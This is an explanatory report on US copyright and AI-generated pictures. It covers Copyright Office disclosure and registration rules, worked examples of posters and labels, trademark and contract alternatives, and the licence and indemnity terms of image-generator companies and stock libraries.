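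ChatGPT Is Eating the World criticised the Office for treating prompts and inpainting differently, since an inpainting user often writes prompts too. The site argues that the Office should ask only whether the person made a minimally creative selection or arrangement, by whatever means. The criticism is reasonable, but Keirsey's picture differs from Allen's. Keirsey decided which areas to replace and combined many separate choices in one picture, whereas Allen mostly chose between whole images, which does not involve arranging anything. The distinction will be harder to defend for newer tools that let people make dozens of local changes by describing them.

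### What to disclose

Applicants have to disclose AI-generated material if there is an "appreciable" amount of it. In the webinar, officials said this means material that would have been creative enough for copyright if a person had made it. Their example was a picture of a car and a deer in a forest. If a person drew the car and the deer and AI generated the forest, the applicant has to disclose the forest. If the person drew everything and used AI only to sharpen the image, there is nothing to disclose. The same goes for someone who asks a chatbot for ideas but uses none of its output in the finished work.

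The disclosure is made on the Standard Application, the Office's general online form. The cheaper Single Application, for one work by one person, has no space for it. The applicant should:

1. Name the human author, or the employer for a work made for hire. The AI system and the company that supplied it should not appear as authors.
2. Describe the human contribution under "Author Created".
3. Describe the AI-generated part under "Material Excluded", for example as "artwork generated by artificial intelligence". This is the disclaimer.
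4. List the part being claimed under "New Material Included". The online system shows an error if the applicant fills in only one of these last two sections.

The description can be short. Officials promised they would never ask for a spreadsheet of every use of AI, and an applicant who is unsure can say that the work contains AI-generated material and wait for the examiner to make contact. The applicant still submits the complete work, including the parts the claim leaves out.

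An artist who plans to alter a drawing or photograph with AI can avoid the disclaimer by registering the original first, even if the public will only ever see the altered version. Officials called this the "cleanest claim in copyright". Sahni could presumably do this with his sunset photograph, although his lawsuit is about the AI-rendered version. But registering the original won't help against someone who copies only what the AI added.

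The Office doesn't require applicants to keep records, but Keirsey's video shows why they are useful. The best records separate what the person did from what the AI did. An illustrator could keep a scan of the original drawing, the unedited AI output and the layered file that combines them. Comparing the unedited output with the finished picture is the easiest way to show what the illustrator changed.

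### Mistakes and false statements

An applicant who forgot to mention AI can correct the omission. If the application is still pending, the guidance is to contact the Office's public information staff, who will add a note for the examiner. If the Office has already registered the work, the owner can file a supplementary registration, which adds a disclaimer but leaves the original registration and its date on the record.

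The obligations of owners of older registrations are less clear. *When Registering Works Incorporating AI-Generated Material, It Pays to Be Truthful* (Chauvet and Mottahed, 2025) describes the disclosure requirement as retroactive, and in its March 2023 guidance the Office did tell earlier applicants to correct inadequate information. But three months later, an official said in the webinar that the Office was not requiring disclosure for works submitted before 16 March 2023, when the guidance took effect. He called a correction a "judgment call", particularly for an owner who was about to sue. Such an owner would be wise to make the correction anyway.

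The Office can cancel a registration if the applicant did not disclose AI material, as it did with the first registration for *Zarya of the Dawn*. A court can disregard a registration if the applicant knew the information was inaccurate and the Office would have refused registration had it known the truth. In *Unicolors v. H&M*, the Supreme Court held that the applicant must have been aware of the inaccuracy or wilfully blind to it, so an honest misunderstanding of the law is not enough. The Copyright Act also sets a fine of up to $2,500 for knowingly making a false statement about an important fact in an application.

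For most businesses, losing the registration would probably hurt more than the fine. The owner might discover the problem in the middle of a lawsuit, after paying lawyers for months. The webinar officials said that even if the registration survives, the owner can't use it to claim AI-generated material that the application failed to mention.

### What registration costs

The Standard Application costs $65 and the Single Application $45. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Proposed Schedule and Analysis of Copyright Fees* (2026), which it sent to Congress on 14 July, would raise these to $85 and $55. The fee for registering a group of two-dimensional artworks would rise from $85 to $130, and the fee for an online correction would fall from $100 to $85.

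The Office had wanted to abolish the Single Application, but kept it after individual creators objected. Artists whose work needs an AI disclaimer still have to use the Standard Application, which now costs $20 more and would cost $30 more under the July proposal.

The Office published its final rule on 18 November 2026, and the new fees take effect on 5 January 2027 (Authors Guild, *Copyright Office Increases Fees in 2027*, 2026). Brachmann reported that the Office had reduced some of the increases, so applicants should check the final schedule rather than the July figures (*Other Barks & Bites for Friday, November 20*, 2026).

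### A poster with four layers

Suppose a designer makes a poster for a jazz festival. An image generator produces the background, a city skyline at night. The designer paints a trumpeter and scans the painting, writes a four-line verse, adds the festival's name and date, and arranges everything on the page. Under the Office's rules, these parts differ in copyright status.

| Layer | What copyright covers | What anyone may copy |
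|---|---|---|
| AI-generated skyline | Nothing | All of the skyline that is visible on the poster |
| Hand-painted trumpeter | The trumpeter as the designer painted it | The idea of a trumpeter on a poster, in their own painting |
| Written text | The verse | The festival's name, the date and other facts or short phrases |
| Layout | The designer's particular combination of the parts, if it is creative enough | A common arrangement, such as a figure in the centre with text below |

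A rival festival could crop out the skyline and put it on its own poster, but it could not reprint the whole poster, because that would copy the trumpeter and the verse. The designer doesn't have to supply a clean copy of the skyline, so the rival would have to fill in whatever the trumpeter and the text cover. Copyright doesn't stop it from using AI to do that.

The layout has the least certain copyright status of any layer. If the designer wove the verse around the trumpet and lined up the figure with the buildings, the designer has a good argument for copyright in the combination. If the designer used a standard template, there may be nothing creative to protect. If an AI tool arranged the page, anyone can copy the layout, just as they can copy the skyline.

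On the application, the designer would claim the painted figure, the text, and the selection, coordination and arrangement of the parts. The disclaimer could read "background artwork generated by artificial intelligence".

The result would change if the designer ran the finished poster through an AI tool to make the painting match the skyline, and the tool repainted the trumpeter's face and coat. The designer would then be in the same position as Kashtanova with *Rose Enigma*, and could claim only the parts of the painting that were still visible. Light sharpening would make no difference. It would be safer to register the painting by itself before combining it with anything. The Single Application should be enough if the designer works alone and owns the painting.

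### Does the Office have to trust applicants?

This system depends on applicants telling the truth. The examiner sees a form and a copy of the picture, and the picture often doesn't show how it was made. The Copyright Alliance's *Three Takeaways When Registering Your Copyright in an AI-Assisted Work* notes that disclosure is ultimately up to the applicant. Kangxin's *Why the US Copyright Office’s AI Copyrightability Report is dysfunctional* argues that AI use is "not possible to audit", because artists use so many tools in so many ways.

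The Office's best-known cases support this objection. It learned about the AI in *Zarya of the Dawn* and in Allen's picture only through publicity. It might not have caught someone who registered an AI-generated picture that never became famous.

The number of registrations also suggests that some applicants don't disclose their use of AI. In June 2023, the Office had received fewer than 100 claims for works known to include AI-generated material. By 21 April 2026, it had registered more than 6,000, according to *Copyright Head Touts 6,000 Registrations Of Human-AI Works* (Schliep, 2026). *Copyright Office Has Registered 7,000+ AI-Element Claims* (Tech Jack Solutions, 2026) reports that Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Office, told a Senate subcommittee on 12 May that the number was over 7,000. These figures cover every kind of work, including books and music.

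The number of registered works that disclose AI is growing fast, but all of them together amount to less than 2% of the 415,780 registrations the U.S. Copyright Office (2025) issued in the 2025 fiscal year alone. This is partly because many people who generate pictures never try to register them, and minor uses of AI don't need a disclaimer. Still, given how common AI tools have become in creative work, it seems likely that a fair number of applicants are not disclosing their use of AI, deliberately or because they don't know the rule.

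The Office's main reply is that it has always relied on applicants in this way. They already have to disclose any material that is in the public domain, that someone else owns, or that they have already published or registered. Examiners can't check all of that either, and the Office receives about half a million applications a year. Its officials described the disclaimer as a flag that alerts courts and the public to material the registration doesn't cover. If the details matter later, the parties to a dispute can investigate them.

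A false application also doesn't create a copyright. A person accused of copying a picture can challenge its registration and demand to know how the picture was made.

This reply is convincing for valuable pictures, where somebody has enough money at stake to investigate, but less so for ordinary ones. A small business that receives a threatening letter with a registration certificate may well pay up or take the picture down, because hiring a lawyer would cost more. Competitors can also see from an honest applicant's certificate that something in the picture is free to copy, a disclosure that a dishonest applicant avoids. Legal penalties reduce the temptation to lie only if people expect someone to check.

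*Stay Original* (Sng, 2025) proposes that the Office change its disclosure requirement and look at whether a work is original, instead of starting with who or what its author was. That might spare applicants some difficult distinctions between human and AI contributions. They would still need to be honest, because a work is original under copyright law only if it comes from the author and was not copied, and an examiner can't tell that from the picture either.

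## What can a company do when someone copies its AI-generated picture?

A company can't sue for copyright infringement over a picture made entirely by AI. If a person made part of the picture, the company can enforce the copyright in that part. It may also have a trademark claim if the copier took its branding too.

### Owning a file and owning a copyright

Owning an object is separate from owning its copyright, as the government argued against Thaler. Under the provision reprinted in Justia's *Ownership of copyright as distinct from ownership of material object* (2024), selling either a painting or its copyright does not transfer the other. Before the current Copyright Act, courts generally presumed that artists who sold a painting also gave up the right to reproduce it unless they had reserved that right, but Congress reversed this presumption.

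A company can own every printed copy of an AI-generated picture and the computer that stores it, and still have no copyright in the picture. If someone steals a box of labels printed with the picture, the company can use property law to recover the labels or their value. If a competitor saves the picture from the company's website, the company still has its file but has no right to control the competitor's copy.

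A company that owns the file can withhold the high-resolution version, so a competitor may have to work from a small web image. That is a minor obstacle now that software can enlarge pictures well.

### What the company loses without copyright

Only the owner of an exclusive right can sue for infringing it, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 5*, the part of the Copyright Act on infringement. An owner who wins can ask the court for:

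- an injunction, which orders the infringer to stop and applies throughout the United States
- the destruction of the infringing copies
- the owner's actual losses plus the infringer's profits, for which the owner has to prove only the infringer's gross revenue
- statutory damages instead of losses and profits, usually $750 to $30,000 per work and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful
- attorney's fees, if the judge thinks they are appropriate.

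Statutory damages are especially useful for pictures, because the loss from a single unauthorised copy is often small and hard to prove. Even for human artists, the statute, as published by GovInfo, generally limits statutory damages and attorney's fees to owners who registered before the infringement began or within three months of first publication. A photographer who missed both deadlines can still register, sue and recover actual losses, but a company with a wholly AI-generated picture can't do any of these.

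If the Copyright Office refuses to register a company's picture, the company can still sue a copier. It has to notify the head of the Office, who then has 60 days to join the case and argue that the work doesn't qualify, but the judge decides. This could help a company that thinks the Office undervalued its staff's contribution to a picture, but not one with a wholly AI-generated picture, unless the judge rejected the human authorship requirement. A pending application is not enough to sue, as internetcases' *AI model training case raising DMCA anticircumvention issues moves forward* notes in describing a recent suit against OpenAI that failed because the plaintiff had no registration.

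### Can it send a takedown notice?

Copyright owners often deal with online copying without going to court, by sending a takedown notice to the website that hosts the copy. The website then removes it to avoid liability. The sender has to state under penalty of perjury that they are authorised to act for the owner of an exclusive right in the work. Nobody can honestly state this about a wholly AI-generated picture, because it has no such owner. For an AI-assisted picture, the sender can honestly state it if the notice concerns copying of the human-made parts.

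A dishonest takedown notice might work at first, since the host has little reason to investigate. But the person who posted the copy can send a counter-notice. To keep its protection from liability, the host then has to restore the picture within 10 to 14 business days unless the company goes to court, where it would have no good case without a copyright.

Under section 512(f) of the DMCA, anyone who knowingly makes an important false statement in a takedown notice can also owe damages and legal fees to the people it harmed. Perkins Coie's *District Court Decision Indicates Liability for Erroneous DMCA Takedowns* (2024) warns that a court can infer knowledge from "head in the sand" business practices, which is a particular risk for companies that send notices without legal advice. These claims have a poor record, however. *512(f) Claim Sent to Trial (Which Didn’t Happen)*, a post on the law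 professor Eric Goldman's blog, lists earlier cases, including one under the heading "In 512(f), the 'F' Stands for 'Futility'", though another entry records an award of damages. A company that had disclaimed the picture as AI-generated in its own registration would be unusually vulnerable to such a claim, because its application would be evidence of what it knew.

A company can also be fined up to $2,500 for putting a false copyright notice on a product, but only if it knew the notice was false and acted with fraudulent intent. A company that honestly but mistakenly believed a few edits had earned copyright would not be liable for the fine.

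### A lemonade label, step by step

Suppose a small company sells a lemonade called Heron Point. Its label has a logo that a staff designer drew, the slogan "Worth the wade", and an AI-generated picture of a heron in sunglasses on a pier. After the drink has been in shops for three years, a rival copies the picture, logo and slogan onto its own lemonade label.

Suppose a company uses an AI-generated picture of a heron with a slogan and a logo drawn by a designer, and someone copies all three. The company should first check which parts copyright covers. It can sue over the logo if the designer's drawing is creative enough. Copyright doesn't cover the slogan, which is too short, or the heron, because it has no human author.

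The company can next turn to trademark law. A trademark is a word, picture or other sign that shows buyers which business a product comes from. According to *Longstanding and Emerging Legal Issues in Trademark Law*, the main concepts in this area are use in commerce, distinctiveness and the likelihood of confusion. None of them depends on a human author, so an AI-generated picture can be a trademark if a company uses it to identify its products.

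| What the rival copied | Claim | What Heron Point must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Logo | Trademark infringement | It used the logo first, the logo is distinctive, and shoppers are likely to think the rival's drink comes from Heron Point or has its approval |
| Slogan | Trademark infringement | The same, including that shoppers see the slogan as a sign of the brand and not just as praise for the drink |
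| Heron and the overall look of the label | Trade dress infringement, a trademark claim about a product's appearance | The look is distinctive, has no practical function that competitors need, and is likely to confuse shoppers |
| Everything together | Unfair competition | The rival is passing off its drink as Heron Point's |

Heron Point has a strong case. The two drinks are the same kind of product with the same label, so shoppers could easily buy the wrong one. The company should collect photographs of the bottles side by side and any complaints from customers who mixed them up. If it wins, the judge can order the rival to stop using the whole label, including the heron. Many online marketplaces also accept trademark complaints, which Heron Point can make honestly.

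Heron Point's case is much weaker if the rival copies only the heron and sells its lemonade under its own name. Heron Point would have to prove that shoppers connect the picture with its brand. Three years of sales and advertising would help, but a company that launched its drink last month might have little evidence. The rival could also argue that its own name, printed in large letters, prevents confusion.

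If a poster shop sells prints of the heron without the logo or slogan, Heron Point probably has no claim. Trademark law stops people from misleading buyers about where goods come from, and few people would think a lemonade company had made the poster. In *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), a company had copied a television series whose copyright had expired and sold it under its own name. The Supreme Court held that the "origin" of the videos, for this part of trademark law, was the company that produced the tapes, not whoever had created the series. Heron Point therefore can't sue under trademark law just because someone copied its picture without credit. A state-law claim based only on the copying would also face the objection that federal copyright law overrides it.

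Dilution is a trademark claim that does not require confusion, but it is available only for marks that are famous among the general public, a standard that a small lemonade company has almost no chance of meeting. Tushnet's blog (2026), by the law professor Rebecca Tushnet, describes a decision that found even the online retailer Shein's complaint insufficient. Shein had not given details of its marketing spending or sales, and its millions of social media followers were weak evidence that people recognised the particular trademarks in the case.

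The best protection for an AI-generated label picture is therefore to make it part of the brand. Heron Point could use the same heron on every bottle and advertisement, keep records of its sales and marketing, and apply to register the picture as a trademark. This makes sense for a mascot it plans to keep for years, but not for a picture it will use in one summer promotion.

### Would secrecy or a design patent help?

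After the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, Reed Smith suggested that trade secrets and design patents might protect material made entirely by AI. Neither is a good substitute for copyright in a published picture.

A trade secret is information that is valuable because other people don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The heron picture could qualify before the launch. If the label printer leaked it to a competitor, Heron Point might have a claim against both of them. Once the bottles are on the shelves, the picture is no longer secret, so trade secret law doesn't prevent a competitor from copying it from the label.

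Secrecy is more useful for things the public never sees, such as unreleased packaging or the prompts and software settings behind a consistent style. But trade secret law protects only against people who obtain or disclose the information improperly. A competitor who studies the finished label and writes a prompt that produces similar pictures does not violate that law.

A design patent covers a new, original and ornamental design for a manufactured article, such as the shape of a bottle or the decoration on it. Heron Point could try to patent a bottle decorated with its heron, but the patent would not cover the picture on a poster. Heron Point would also have to apply within a year of making the design public.

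The bigger problem is that design patents need a human inventor. The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) tells examiners to reject every claim in an application that lists an AI system as an inventor. The guidance allows people to use AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, but a person must still have conceived the invention, which means forming "a definite and permanent idea" of the complete invention. The same test applies to designs.

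Prompting alone will often fail that test, because a design is the way something looks, and a person who asks for a heron on a pier doesn't know what the heron will look like until the AI generates it. A designer who sketches the decorated bottle and uses AI to tidy up the drawing has a much better claim, but probably also has copyright in the sketch.

The Patent Office generally presumes that the people named in an application are the real inventors, so a company might get a patent for a design that AI produced. But if the company sued a competitor, the competitor could investigate how the designer had worked and challenge the patent.

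### The company can be sued over its own picture

An AI-generated picture can infringe someone else's copyright even if it has no copyright of its own. If Heron Point's heron closely copied a cartoon bird from the image generator's training data, the cartoon's copyright owner could sue Heron Point for printing the heron, even if nobody at the company had seen the cartoon. Heron Point would still be liable if it could prove that it had no reason to suspect infringement, but the judge could then reduce the statutory damages to as little as $200 per work.

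The copyright owner still has to prove that the new picture copied protected expression. A freelance artist claimed that the publisher Hachette had used AI to turn his artwork into covers for Sandra Brown novels. In July 2026, a New York judge dismissed the claims because the artist had not shown that the covers were substantially similar to his art, according to Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*. As the headline indicates, the dismissal may not be final.

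AI pictures can also cause trademark problems. If an image generator put a famous logo on the heron's cap, shoppers might think the logo's owner had endorsed the lemonade. In December 2025, a New York judge let copyright infringement and trademark dilution claims against OpenAI based on AI output proceed past an early request to dismiss them, according to Barry Sookman's blog (2025). The judge did not decide whether OpenAI was liable, and the case was against the developer, not a customer.

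Copyright owners may prefer to sue developers, who have more money and can change their systems. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025 for both direct infringement (making or distributing unlawful copies itself) and secondary infringement (being responsible for copying by its users), according to Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman*. Midjourney answered that it can't police tens of millions of users and relies on copyright owners to notify it of problems, Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* reports. If courts accept that answer, copyright owners will have more reason to pursue the businesses that publish the pictures.

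Before printing an AI-generated picture, a company should run a reverse image search and check the picture for familiar characters and logos. These checks won't catch everything, but they cost much less than replacing thousands of labels.

### Can a defendant argue that the plaintiff used AI?

A search found no US decision from 2025 or 2026 in which a defendant defeated an infringement claim by showing that AI had generated the plaintiff's picture. In the two closest disputes, the defendants made different arguments about AI.

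In *Vedros v. Sterling Group*, Nick Vedros sued Sterling, which sells puppies, for using his photograph of a dog with its front paws on a scale while a cat looked on. Vedros had taken the picture for a diet dog food campaign, and Sterling used all of it above a 2016 blog post about canine obesity. Sterling argued that Vedros had suffered no real market harm because AI could have generated something similar, and cited Thaler's case in support.

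Chief Judge Matthew Brann of the federal court in central Pennsylvania rejected Sterling's argument on 14 May 2026. Reed Smith's *This is not the defense you're looking for* quotes his reply that Sterling could perhaps, depending on its talent, also repaint the *Mona Lisa*. Under Sterling's reasoning, copyright would protect only works that no person or machine could recreate. Brann added that Thaler's case "provides no such support".

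That is clearly right, because Thaler's case was about how a picture was actually made, and nobody claimed that Vedros had used AI. PetaPixel's *‘AI Could Have Made It,’ Blogger Claims After Photographer Sues* (2026) reports that Brann said actual AI use would have affected the photograph's protection. Human artists can take some comfort from the decision, since better image generators won't weaken their copyright in work they made themselves.

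Vedros's case also shows why statutory damages matter. PetaPixel expects a small award because the blog post had only 43 views. But Vedros registered the photograph in 2014, before Sterling used it, so he should be able to claim statutory damages without proving that the post cost him money.

A defendant with evidence of AI use would have a much better argument, especially if the copied part was AI-generated. The plaintiff's registration certificate carries automatic weight as evidence only if it dates from within five years of publication, and the defendant can challenge it even then. The plaintiff might have to produce drafts, prompts and layered files in reply.

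The defendant could also challenge the registration by alleging that the plaintiff knowingly hid the use of AI. The judge would then have to ask the head of the Copyright Office whether the Office would have refused the application if it had known about the AI. Even an honest plaintiff could face an expensive investigation.

### The order in the Midjourney case

Midjourney has asked Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. about their own use of AI because it wants the information for two defences, fair use and "unclean hands". Under the unclean hands defence, a court can refuse to help a plaintiff whose own serious misconduct is directly related to the case. Midjourney is not seeking the information to show that the studios' characters lack human authors.

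On 15 June 2026, a magistrate judge in California ordered the studios to produce some of what Midjourney wanted, as Atkins (2026) reported in *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*. According to the law professor's post *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (2026), the studios must provide documents showing when they approved AI-generated images or videos that feature the works in the lawsuit and are intended for consumers. They must also provide documents on any AI tools they developed, trained or considered developing for that purpose, including the training data.

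The judge refused to make the studios disclose information about AI tools not intended for consumers. He also rejected the argument that the studios, by using AI themselves, would concede that Midjourney's copying was transformative. Copying is transformative when it serves a new purpose, which can favour fair use. Whether Midjourney's copying was transformative depends on what Midjourney did with the studios' works.

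The studios had agreed to identify the prompts that produced the Midjourney images in their complaints. The judge did not make them hand over the prompts they had tried but left out, because those would reveal their lawyers' thinking. Tushnet criticises this part of the order in a blog post because it makes it harder to find out how much effort it takes to get Midjourney to produce an infringing picture. The concern is fair, but the judge noted that the case involves tens of millions of prompts from Midjourney's subscribers, which should provide better evidence of ordinary use.

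On 9 July, Grant (2026) reported in *Midjourney strikes back* that Midjourney had asked for a review of the order. According to Gizmodo, Midjourney's lawyer argued that evidence of the studios "doing the very thing they seek to punish" was central to both defences.

The documents could still matter for authorship in a later case. If they showed that a studio had generated a new poster with AI, someone accused of copying the poster could argue that parts of it had no copyright.

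## What can be sold or licensed when a picture has no copyright?

A designer can charge for an AI-generated picture even if nobody owns the copyright in it. The client may be paying for the designer's time, a high-resolution file or a promise that no other client will get the same picture. But the designer can't sell the client a right to stop strangers from copying the picture.

### Why copyright binds strangers and a contract does not

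Copyright makes it illegal for anyone to copy a picture without permission, and a licence is that permission. A photographer can sue a website that copies a photograph even if they have never dealt with each other. With an exclusive licence, the photographer also promises that nobody else will get permission, and the client can sue infringers directly. Unlike copyright, a contract binds only the people who agree to it.

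Suppose a designer generates a picture of a lighthouse and sells it to a hotel for $3,000 as "exclusive". The hotel posts the picture on its website, and a souvenir shop copies it onto mugs. If the designer had painted the lighthouse, the hotel could sue the shop for infringement. Because AI generated the whole picture, neither the hotel nor the designer can. They can't sue the shop for breach of contract either, because it never promised them anything. The shop can keep selling the mugs unless shoppers would think the hotel was behind them, which could support a trademark claim.

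The hotel may have a claim against the designer if the designer said the hotel would own the copyright. The hotel could ask for its money back, but a refund wouldn't stop the mugs from being sold. A designer who agreed only not to supply the picture to anyone else has kept that promise.

If the designer sold the same lighthouse picture to a second hotel, the first hotel could sue the designer for breaking their agreement. The second hotel could probably keep using the picture if it hadn't known about that agreement.

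Brooks (2026) tells businesses in *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough* that certainty about owning AI-assisted work now "lives primarily in contracts". This holds for disputes between the designer and the hotel, but a contract between them gives neither one certainty against the souvenir shop.

### What do Midjourney, OpenAI and Adobe give their users?

The designer also has a contract with the company that runs the image generator. Under Midjourney's *Terms of Service* (2026), in effect since 27 May, users own what they create "to the fullest extent possible under applicable law". In the United States, that does not include copyright in a wholly AI-generated picture. Midjourney's help page, *Using Images & Videos Commercially*, says more simply that users own all their images, and that the company does not give guidance on copyright. A designer who read only the help page could easily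 promise a client more rights than the designer has.

Midjourney's terms also make it harder for a designer to sell exclusivity. By default, other users can see and remix a picture. Midjourney promises its "best efforts" to keep pictures private only for users with its Stealth feature, which now comes with the Pro and Mega plans. Companies with more than $1 million in annual revenue need one of those plans to own their pictures. A designer on a cheaper plan may therefore have given every other Midjourney user permission to rework the lighthouse before the hotel saw it.

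Users also give Midjourney a permanent, irrevocable licence to copy, adapt and sublicense whatever they upload. This matters most to artists who start from their own drawings, as Kashtanova did with *Rose Enigma*. They keep the copyright in the drawing, but they can't later promise a client that nobody else has permission to use it.

OpenAI words the transfer more carefully. Its *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual users in the United States, assign users all the company's "right, title, and interest, if any" in the output. Lawyers call this a quitclaim, meaning that the company hands over whatever rights it has without promising that it has any. OpenAI also warns that other users may receive similar output, which the assignment doesn't cover. Users may not claim that a person made the output when AI did, so a designer who passes off the lighthouse picture as hand-painted misleads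 the hotel and breaks the agreement with OpenAI.

In its terms for Firefly and its other generative features, effective 23 April, Adobe (2026) treats the output as the user's content but warns that it "may not be protectable by Intellectual Property Rights". Users must also keep any labels that Adobe's software adds to show where a picture came from, so a client may be able to tell from the file that AI was used.

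### Who pays if someone sues over the picture?

An AI-generated picture can infringe someone else's copyright, so business customers often want an indemnity, a promise to cover their costs if a third party sues. The three companies offer very different amounts of protection.

| Service | Who has protection | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | No users. They have to cover Midjourney's costs if their use leads to a claim against it. | None offered |
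| OpenAI, individual terms | No users. Businesses using these terms have to cover OpenAI's costs. | None offered |
| OpenAI, API and Enterprise | The customer, with exceptions | No cap in the May 2025 business agreement |
| Adobe Firefly | Customers on certain business plans and their affiliates, with exceptions | $10,000 per picture or claim |

The third row combines two documents. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, promise the indemnity to businesses that use its models through the API, which lets developers connect their own software to the models, and to those on its Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare plans. The business agreement OpenAI published in May 2025 exempts this indemnity from the usual limit on liability, but OpenAI may have replaced that version since.

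Adobe's cap is a third of the usual $30,000 maximum for statutory damages on one work. Its promise also excludes beta features and other companies' models, according to Adobe's Firefly product description (2024). A designer who switches to another company's model inside an Adobe program could lose the protection without noticing.

A user who edits a picture can also lose this protection. OpenAI's indemnity does not apply if the customer modified the output or combined it with products from elsewhere. Adobe excludes claims that arise from a modification, even one made in Adobe's own software, or from combining the output with other material. But modifying and combining are two of the main ways to get copyright in an AI-assisted picture. A designer who paints a lighthouse keeper into the generated scene gains copyright in the keeper and may lose OpenAI's protection for the whole picture. Adobe's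 exclusion is slightly narrower, because a claim about the untouched background arguably doesn't arise from the modification.

Adobe's indemnity to the designer may not protect the hotel either. It covers claims about use by Adobe's customer and the customer's affiliates, and a client is neither. A client that wants this protection may need to generate the picture through its own Adobe account.

These promises cover the user's cost of being sued, so none of them helps when someone else, such as the souvenir shop, copies the user's picture.

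### Stock libraries

The big stock libraries disagree about whether to accept AI-generated pictures from contributors. Shutterstock does not accept them, according to its *Content Policy Updates* page, because contributors must prove that they own what they submit. It reasons that AI models draw on many artists' work, so ownership "cannot be assigned to an individual". Pond5, which Shutterstock owns, gives a similar explanation. The Copyright Office's reason for refusing registration, however, has nothing to do with training.

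Getty Images banned AI submissions in 2022, citing "open questions with respect to the copyright of outputs", as Hyperallergic's *Citing Copyright Concerns, Getty Images Bans AI-Generated Content* reported. A year later, it told contributors that the ban included pictures made with Adobe's new Firefly tools, according to PetaPixel's *Getty Specifically Calls Out Adobe Firefly in Its Latest Rejection of AI* (2023).

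Adobe Stock accepts AI-generated pictures if contributors label them. Adobe's *Generative AI content guidelines* (2026) require contributors to have "all necessary rights". Contributors who take this to mean owning the copyright could not honestly claim to have those rights for a wholly AI-generated picture. In its FAQ, Adobe (2026) tells contributors to check their AI tool's terms and says it can't advise on them. The smaller library MotionElements also accepts AI content but requires contributors to keep it in a separate account, according to its *Policy on AI-generated content and contributor accounts*.

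Buyers rarely get exclusivity from a stock library, whether a person or an AI made the picture. Under the Adobe Stock licence of 16 January, Adobe (2026) grants non-exclusive rights and forbids buyers to claim ownership to stop others from using the picture. A 2024 version of Shutterstock's *Terms of Service* also gave buyers non-exclusive rights. In its April licence, Getty Images (2026) invites customers who want exclusive use of a royalty-free picture to discuss a buy-out. Buying out a photograph can keep competitors from lawfully using it, but buying out a wholly AI-generated picture could only stop Getty from supplying more copies.

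A customer who pays for a picture can end up with less freedom than someone who copies it for free. Adobe's standard licence doesn't allow buyers to sell mugs whose main attraction is the picture. If the souvenir shop bought an AI-generated picture of a lighthouse from Adobe Stock under that licence, it would break the agreement by selling the mugs, but it would have made no such agreement if it had copied the same picture from the hotel's website.

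Customers pay for convenience and some legal protection. Adobe covers paid stock pictures, including those labelled as AI-generated, for up to $10,000 each. Getty and Shutterstock refuse AI pictures from contributors but sell access to their own AI generators. Getty Images' *Generate new AI images or modify our creative imagery* page lists up to $50,000 of protection per picture, and uncapped protection on custom plans. Regenerating a picture, however many times, doesn't count as modifying it, but Getty won't pay for problems caused by changes the customer makes afterwards, or by prompts that include protected material the customer had no right to use.

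On 11 June, Shutterstock (2026) announced a platform on which customers adapt contributors' pictures with AI and contributors still earn royalties. Customers get a stronger licence this way than by generating a picture from scratch, because the photographer's copyright still covers whatever remains visible of the original photograph.

### What should a commissioning contract include?

Standard design contracts assume that the designer will create a copyrighted work and transfer the copyright to the client. Brooks advises creative businesses to cover warranties, indemnities, disclosure, ownership of AI output and the risk that the output has no copyright in their contracts. Suppose the hotel now wants a poster with a lighthouse keeper who will become its mascot, and is willing to let the designer use AI.

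The designer should disclose which AI tools and account plan they used and which parts of the poster AI generated. "Tell us if you use AI" is too vague, because people draw the line in different places. Adobe Stock doesn't require a label when a contributor uses AI only to extend a background, but the Copyright Office might well require the hotel to disclaim the same background if it contains enough new detail. The contract should therefore use the Office's test rather than a stock library's.

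**Warranties.** A warranty is a promise that a fact is true, and the person who gave it may owe money if it is false. Designers commonly warrant that their work is original and that they own all rights in it. A designer who signs that clause probably breaks the contract by delivering an AI-generated poster, even if nobody ever copies it. The designer could more accurately warrant that they drew the keeper, had the right to use the AI tool commercially and did not ask it to imitate anyone's work.

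**Minimum human contribution.** The contract should name the parts of the poster that the designer must draw by hand. For example, it could require the designer to draw the keeper's face, body and clothes and to keep those lines visible in the finished poster. The hotel could instead require the poster to be "at least 50% human-made", but the parties would have no obvious way to measure that, and counting hours of work would be no better. The designer should also deliver the original drawing and the layered files, which the hotel would need in a dispute.

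**Failed registration.** The contract should settle who loses money if the Office refuses to register the poster. The hotel might pay $4,000 on delivery and another $1,000 once the Office registers the keeper mascot. Or the designer could agree to redraw the rejected parts, or the hotel could accept the risk in return for a lower price. The clause needs to name the mascot, because the Office might register only the poster's text, and the designer could then claim the last payment for a registration that doesn't cover the mascot. It should also make an exception if the Office refuses because the hotel made a mistake on the form.

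A clause that makes the designer pay for every loss protects the hotel only up to the amount the designer can afford. A freelancer who earned $5,000 from the poster probably could not pay to replace a national advertising campaign. For a mascot, requiring the designer to draw it by hand will probably protect the hotel better than the right to sue afterwards.

### Why can't the contract call it a work made for hire?

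Many client contracts describe everything the designer delivers as a "work made for hire". That label can't create a copyright in the AI-generated parts. The D.C. Circuit held in Thaler's case that the work-for-hire rule only transfers rights that start with a human creator.

The work-for-hire label often doesn't apply to human work either. A freelancer's commissioned work qualifies only if it is one of the kinds listed in the Copyright Act, such as a contribution to a magazine or part of a film, and both sides sign a written agreement. A stand-alone poster for a hotel usually isn't on the list, so clients often add an assignment, which transfers any copyright the designer owns.

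An assignment can't create a copyright either, but it is still worth including because it would give the hotel the copyright in the hand-drawn keeper. If it covers rights "in any country, if any", a broader version of OpenAI's wording, it would also transfer any foreign rights the designer might have in the AI-generated parts.

### Can a contract forbid copying a picture that nobody owns?

Reed Smith suggested using limited licence terms, as well as trade secrets and design patents, to protect content made entirely by AI. The hotel might, for instance, offer its pictures only to visitors who click a button agreeing not to copy them. The agreement wouldn't bind people who found the pictures elsewhere, and it might not be enforceable even against those who clicked.

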